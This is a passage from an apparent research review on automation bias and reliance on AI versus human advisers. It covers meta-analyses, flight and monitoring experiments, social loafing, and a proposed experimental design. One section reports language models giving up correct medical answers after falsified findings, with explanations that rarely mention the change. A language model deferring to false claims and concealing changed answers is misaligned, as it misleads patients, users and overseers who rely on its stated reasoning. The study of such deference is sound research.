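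Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They found a preference for AI (d = 0.27) when people see it as more capable than humans and don't think the decision needs personal treatment, and a preference for humans (d = −0.50) when either condition fails. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), a press release about the study, gives the example of skin cancer patients, who may prefer a human doctor even to a more accurate AI because they want someone to consider their particular circumstances.

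A randomly chosen person who rated an AI would give a better rating than a randomly chosen person who rated a human about 58% of the time when d = 0.27, and about 36% of the time when d = −0.50. Individual studies vary a great deal around these averages. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives an 80% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's true effect should fall four times out of five. For the situations that favour AI, the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.67 after eight outliers are removed, so a new study of this kind could well find a preference for humans.

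*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 consumers and found an average aversion to AI of d = −0.21. It describes this resistance as often "an artifact of how researchers study it". The effects were smaller in more realistic studies, and in recent years aversion came close to zero, especially for judgements of competence. Robots drew the most negative reactions in this meta-analysis, whereas Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms.

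The third, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, separates people who must decide whether to accept a recommendation from bystanders who only evaluate it. Decision-makers preferred human advice, though less strongly when the decision had little to do with them personally. Bystanders showed no significant preference. Qin and colleagues likewise found more appreciation of AI in attitudes than in behaviour. By contrast, the radiologists and loan officers in the experiments above favoured humans in their ratings but showed no preference in their decisions.

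None of these averages measures deference to wrong advice. Many of the underlying studies don't involve advice. The articles that Qin and colleagues pooled include studies of job applicants' views on hiring algorithms, customers' reactions to robot restaurants and readers' trust in machine-written news. Their list, which ends in 2022, leaves out the 2021 X-ray experiment. The studies that do involve advice are relevant only if they separate right recommendations from wrong ones.

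People who state a preference between human and AI advice may also never face that choice at work. A radiologist whose software displays a diagnosis isn't choosing between the software and a colleague. She may wish she had the colleague's opinion and still accept the software's mistake because it looks plausible and the next patient is waiting.

### When the decision-maker is itself an AI

Language models now make decisions using reports from tools and people, and researchers have begun to run advice experiments on them. In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) asked ChatGPT-4 to combine two forecasts. The forecasts came labelled "human" or "machine learning", or with no source identified, and the model also saw each source's latest error.

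When both sources had similarly high errors, ChatGPT-4 gave a forecast labelled as human 1.5 points less weight out of 100 than one from an unidentified source. This reduction is small, about the same as the effect of five extra units of error in the previous round. The machine-learning label made almost no difference. ChatGPT-4's trust scores didn't differ significantly between the labels in this condition, so even a language model's stated trust can be a poor guide to its behaviour.

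In Feng and colleagues' regression, each extra unit of error reduced the weight the model gave a forecast by 0.29 points if the label was human and 0.30 if it was machine learning. The model also gave human forecasts slightly less weight regardless of the size of the error. Feng and colleagues also conclude that the model penalized human errors more severely than machine errors, but the regression doesn't show this.

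A medical pilot found a much bigger difference in the opposite direction. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) gave four of Anthropic's Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Each model first answered from the image alone. It then received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist, and answered again. The table shows how often models abandoned a correct answer.

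| Model | Right answers at the start | Gave way to the tool | Gave way to the "radiologist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 43% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 8% | 77% |

Based on the 2021 X-ray experiment, Roy and colleagues had predicted no difference between advice from the tool and advice from the radiologist. They found that no model accepted a false claim from the tool in a case where it had rejected the claim from the radiologist, and the difference was significant for the two newest models. The models' written explanations rarely mentioned that the answer had changed. For example, Opus 5 first described a diaphragm as normally curved, then described it as flattened after receiving the false claim.

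The researchers acknowledge that their manipulation is "less clean" than the one in the X-ray experiment, where only the label changed. In this experiment, the tool's finding arrived as structured data, and only if the model called the tool, while the radiologist's finding always appeared as ordinary text in the conversation. Sonnet 5 called the tool in 8 of its 15 cases and accepted the finding in three of those eight (37.5%). The other seven cases counted as resistance, although the model never saw the tool's claim. The models may also have treated the radiologist's sentence as something the user believed, and language models are known to agree with their users too readily.

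Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacks two conditions, a machine's finding delivered as ordinary text and a radiologist's finding delivered through a tool. Adding them would complete a 2 × 2 design and separate the effect of the finding's labelled source from the effect of how it is delivered. The study also tested only 20 of the 251 planned cases.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, ran a larger study but had no human source of advice. They had 11 model configurations look for security flaws in computer code, using notes from an analysis tool. Compared with true notes about the same operations, notes that falsely said a safety check was present reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely said a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy. The models seem to look for a check when a note says it is missing, but have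 less reason to look when a note says it is present.

When the researchers told one of the models to check each claim, it refuted 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false alarms. We don't know whether models would check a human reviewer's reassurances more carefully than a tool's. The result is a reason for any study comparing the two to give both advisers the same kind of error. If the tool's mistakes were mostly reassurances and the human's mostly alarms, the models would appear to defer to the tool.

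### Source effects next to advice effects

We can estimate both the advice effect and the source effect from a few experiments. When the measure is weight of advice, the person's first estimate is the no-advice baseline.

| Experiment | Measure | Advice effect | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real or computer-generated faces | Agreed with wrong guidance | +13 points | +3 points |
| Sad or happy faces, same human answers | Changed their answer | +7 points | +21 points |
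| Number questions, AI or online worker | Weight of advice | 0.45 | +0.12 |
| Number questions, algorithm or experts | Weight of advice | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| City forecasts, enterprise AI or expert | Fitted weight | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| City forecasts, personal AI or expert | Fitted weight | 0.55 | 0.00 |

The rows come from Pearson and colleagues, Glickman and Sharot, Hou and Jung (two rows), and Liu and Sinchaisri (two rows). The first row is rough because its no-advice baseline comes from an earlier study with different participants.

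In five of the six rows, the source effect is less than a third of the advice effect. Comparing only AI advice with no advice in these experiments would therefore have measured mostly the effect of advice in general. The exception is Glickman and Sharot's experiment, which compared a trained AI with an ordinary participant. The human adviser had little credibility, so human advice had little effect and the AI label could add much more.

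Differences in credibility could explain source effects of this size without any special attitude to machines. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 17,296 people, found that they moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality and 48% towards those who sounded good. That 16-point difference is larger than every source effect in the table except Glickman and Sharot's. *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) has a design suited to this problem. It compares algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two, and varies whether participants receive explicit information about accuracy.

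Experiments have not consistently found that people favour one kind of adviser over the other. When only the adviser's label differed, laypeople often favoured the AI, including in experiments by Bogert and colleagues, but Vodrahalli and colleagues found that the favoured adviser changed with the task. The Dutch school-board studies found no significant difference, and in the aircraft survey the favoured adviser depended on how much training it had supposedly received.

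Expertise also doesn't consistently predict whether people favour advice from an algorithm or a person. Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation among laypeople even for predicting romantic attraction, although researchers they asked had predicted the opposite. Professional forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. The radiologists in the 2021 study showed similar scepticism in their ratings of the advice but not in their diagnoses, and those in the 2023 study were, if anything, slightly more willing to accept correct advice when it came from an AI.

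## Missed alarms and reliance built up over time

Most of the experiments above give people a piece of advice, label its source and record what they do with it. This design can't produce an omission error, which starts when an aid fails to raise an alarm, so the West Point experiment couldn't measure omissions.

Critics can argue that short label experiments miss the original problem. Researchers first studied automation bias in people who supervise reliable systems while busy with other work. Someone who has seen an aid catch every fault for an hour may stop looking at the gauges without weighing any advice or thinking about who gave it. People who respond equally to a score from an algorithm and a score from a consultant may still monitor one less closely than the other after a month.

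The experiments also leave little time for reliance to develop. Participants in the first Dutch school-board study dealt with their adviser once, and the doctors in the 2021 X-ray study saw eight cases. Even the mammography experiment, which began with ten correct suggestions to build trust, had only 50 images.

A long record of success gives people a reason to check less. After n correct results and no failures, 1/(n + 2) is a simple estimate of the chance that the next result is wrong, which is about 8% after ten results and 1% after 100. If each check takes time away from other work, checking everything may be worthwhile at 8% but not at 1%.

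The same reasoning applies to a colleague with a perfect record, so reliance that grows with experience need not be specific to machines. But people might expect a colleague to get tired and a program to continue as it began. Suppose they check 80% of results from either source at first, but an hour later check 65% of the colleague's and 50% of the program's. A short experiment would show no difference in checking between the two sources, while a long one would show a difference of 15 percentage points.

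### The flight-simulation experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a computerised monitoring aid with people who had none. Skitka's report to NASA describes in more detail what appears to be the same experiment, the flight task in which the aid gave six wrong instructions. The 80 students each watched the instruments while using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and the tracking took most of their attention. Over eight sessions of about eight minutes each, they had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button.

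Half of the students had the aid, which failed to announce six events that the gauges or the map still showed. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%).

In the 1999 study, students with the aid gave an average of 88.7 correct responses across all 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where it worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it was silent or wrong. The paper's abstract reports that students without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true only of those 12 events. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said this disparity "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design.

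Students who used the aid guessed, on average, that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Overestimating the aid therefore doesn't explain why they missed events. They stopped watching closely even though they thought it missed almost a fifth of events.

Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. The correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. They answered this question after the task, so some may have been explaining their mistakes in hindsight. If the feeling did contribute to the errors, a human assistant could produce it too.

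Skitka concluded that automation bias is "something unique to automated decision making contexts". The experiment doesn't support this, because its control group had no assistance. A student with a crewmate who called out 94 of every 100 events might also have stopped looking, so the 2.26 extra missed events combine any effect of having advice with any effect of that advice being automated.

### What a human lookout would have to match

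In the flight task, the human-advice control would be a crewmate who watches the instruments and calls out events. In a hospital, it could be a second radiologist who marks suspicious areas before the participant sees the scan.

The human and the machine would need the same hit rate, meaning the share of real events they report, and the same rate of false alarms, because people learn to ignore a lookout who often raises the alarm for nothing. They would also need to report events equally fast. If a program announces an event instantly and a crewmate takes three seconds, participants working with the crewmate have more time to spot the event themselves.

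Two lookouts can miss the same number of events and still need different amounts of checking. Suppose a program and a human crewmate each miss six events in 100. The program misses every event of one rare type, while the crewmate misses six unrelated events, perhaps after being distracted. Participants who notice the program's weakness can limit their checking to that type of event, but they can't predict the crewmate's lapses. For a fair comparison, both lookouts must miss the same events in the same order.

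Researchers could do this by recording a real person doing the job and replaying the record to everyone, while telling half of the participants that it came from a program. The supposed program would then have a person's uneven reaction times and lapses, which might seem odd. A program's steady record would seem just as odd if it were attributed to a person, because nobody reacts in exactly half a second every time for an hour. Researchers could run both versions to see whether the result depends on the style of the record.

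The participant's relationship with a partner is harder to control. Participants may feel rude checking a colleague's work, but not a warning system's. But a colleague might also notice that the participant is being lazy. A researcher could reduce these differences by putting the human partner in another room and telling all participants the same thing about who will see their results.

In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo and colleagues, 2020), people reported feeling less control over an outcome when a robot could also have acted than when they worked alone. A human partner had a similar effect, but an air pump that influenced the task in the same way did not. An AI presented as a teammate may therefore be closer to a human partner than a simple alarm is, so researchers who compare "a machine" with a person should say which kind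 of machine they mean.

### People also check less when they have a human partner

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. If it affects people who supervise automation, some of the carelessness that researchers have attributed to working with a machine may come from sharing the work.

The first evidence came when *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) added a second person to the flight task and tested whether crews make fewer errors than individuals. In the version described in the NASA report, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, all with the automated aid. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems to simulate other duties.

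Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and having a co-pilot made no significant difference. If two people each missed events at that rate, independently of each other, both would miss the same event only about 0.6 times out of six. The pairs don't seem to have done nearly that well. But the co-pilots may have been absorbed in their arithmetic, and the researchers didn't measure how often each person looked at the instruments, so the result isn't clear evidence of loafing.

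The same experiment shows why researchers should measure omissions separately. Training students about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not the number of unannounced events they missed.

Later experiments at the Technical University of Berlin directly recorded whether participants checked the automation's advice. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant. An automated system diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber and proposed an action. To verify each diagnosis, participants had to click two buttons that revealed the raw data. They also had two other tasks to do at the same time.

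Half of the participants believed that the person at the next workstation was checking the same system, and that a fault would count as caught if either of them found it, but everyone worked alone. The researchers had participants wait for their supposed partner to connect the two computers.

Participants who thought they had a partner fully checked 85 of 144 diagnoses on average (59%), compared with 112 (78%) for those working alone. Over the 48 minutes, the number of checks fell slightly in the first group and rose slightly in the second. Believing that they had a human partner was therefore enough to produce the pattern that researchers associate with growing reliance on machines.

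The researchers also counted how many of the 144 diagnoses had been checked by at least one of two supposed partners. The total was 125, not significantly more than the 112 checked by people working alone. Two people who each checked as much as the solo participants, and chose their checks independently, would have covered about 137. The sample was small, so pairs may still have had some advantage. The system never failed, so the experiment couldn't test whether less checking led to missed faults.

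Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, assigned 46 people to work alone, with a supposed crewmate, or with a supposed crewmate and the expectation of individual feedback. Those who had a crewmate but expected no individual feedback checked less than the other groups and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people in that condition found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, while those who expected individual feedback did about as well as people working alone. Cymek and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Domeinski and colleagues (2007), in which a supposed partner reduced checking and increased the risk of omission errors.

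All of these experiments include a human partner, but none can show whether people rely more on a machine than on a person, because every group used the automation and the partner was a second person supervising it. A human-advice control would replace the automation with a person.

An experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022), described in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek and colleagues, 2023), comes closer. Two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person's work was almost free of errors, the second checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole job alone. Participants relied on a human's track record much as operators are said to rely on a machine's.

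*Lean back or lean in?* then reports an experiment with a robot in the first position. Participants searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. One group searched alone. The other received images on which an industrial robot called Panda had supposedly marked the defects. To make this believable, Panda moved a webcam over real circuit boards, but it had no software for finding defects.

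The robot's marks were perfect for the first 240 images, which contained 72 defects. In the last 80 images, the robot failed to mark five of the 24 defects. People working alone found 4.23 of these five on average, missing about 15%, while people working with the robot found 3.30, missing about 34%.

The evidence for this difference is moderate. The final analysis included 42 people, and the reported p-value of .029 is evidently one-sided. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that the robot improved performance, would give about .06.

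People working with the robot searched about as much of each board, and for about as long, as people working alone. The researchers suggest that those with the robot paid less attention and so looked at the defects without noticing them. The statistical comparisons of area and time cover only the first three quarters of the task, before the robot missed anything. Still, the result is a reason not to measure reliance only by counting checks, since someone can open every image and take in very little.

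The red marks might also have drawn attention away from unmarked defects, regardless of who made the marks. No group received marks from a person, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a robot partner from the effect of receiving work that a reliable partner has already checked.

### An experiment with three groups

*Social Loafing with Robots* (Onnasch and Panayotidis, 2020) compared human and robot partners. Participants filled gift bags with cotton balls of particular colours, either working separately alongside the partner or contributing to a shared total. The type of partner had no detectable effect on how much they did or how many mistakes they made. Participants said they made the least effort when sharing work with the robot, but they also thought the robot performed worse than the human, so the two partners weren't matched on perceived performance. The task also didn't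 involve checking the partner's results, so participants couldn't make omission errors by trusting their partner.

The table shows what each kind of experiment has measured. The numbers in different rows aren't comparable.

| Experiment | No partner | Human partner | Machine partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight task: unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 0.18 | not tested | 2.44 |
| Chemical plant (2016): diagnoses checked, out of 144 | 112 | 85 | not tested |
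| Circuit boards: unmarked defects found, out of 5 | 4.23 | not tested | 3.30 |
| Gift bags: work completed | similar | similar | similar |

A better test would fill all three columns for a task in which the participant depends on the partner to find problems. Researchers could adapt the circuit-board experiment as follows:

1. They randomly assign people to search alone, after a human partner or after an AI partner. All participants see the same images and have a second task that competes for their attention.
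2. Both partners produce the same marks at the same speed for several hundred images. Participants get the same information about each partner's accuracy and the same expectations about individual feedback.
3. Late in the session, both partners miss the same defects. The group searching alone sees these images at the same point.
4. The software records which parts of each image people examine, how long they take and which defects they find.

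The group working alone shows how performance changes with practice and fatigue. Without it, researchers could mistake the effects of fatigue for growing trust. In the circuit-board experiment, people in both groups searched a smaller area over time, probably in part because they learned where defects never appeared.

With all three groups, researchers could separate the effect of receiving advice on late misses from the effect of its source. If people miss 15% of the late defects alone, 31% with a human partner and 34% with an AI, the source accounts for only 3 of the 19 extra percentage points.

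To test whether reliance grows faster with a machine, researchers can compare the decline in checking:

extra decline with the AI = (early checks − late checks with the AI) − (early checks − late checks with the human)

In the earlier example, checks fall from 80% to 50% with the program and from 80% to 65% with the colleague, so the decline is 15 percentage points larger with the program. Researchers can't measure this difference with a single labelled recommendation because it covers only one point in time.

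When the failure comes late, the first missed defect gives the cleanest measure of accumulated reliance, because participants have had no recent reason for doubt. However, one defect per person provides little information. Using several makes the estimate more precise, but anyone who spots the first may search more carefully afterwards, so the estimate mixes initial reliance with the reaction to discovering a failure. Researchers could analyse the first missed defect separately and use the rest to see how quickly people start checking again.

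That recovery could differ between human and machine partners even if reliance before the failure was the same. Romeo and Conti note that a system's first failure can be especially damaging to trust. In the loan experiment by Rieger and colleagues, an obvious mistake reduced the use of human and machine advice equally, but it came after only six good recommendations. After several hundred, people might excuse a colleague's mistake as bad luck but conclude that a program is broken, or they might excuse the program and lose trust in the colleague.

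The experiment would need many more people than the Berlin circuit-board experiment, which had 20 in its robot group. The number of late defects those 20 people found had a standard deviation of about 1.6. With similar variation, researchers would need about 160 people with each kind of partner for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a defect out of five, using a two-sided test at the 5% level.
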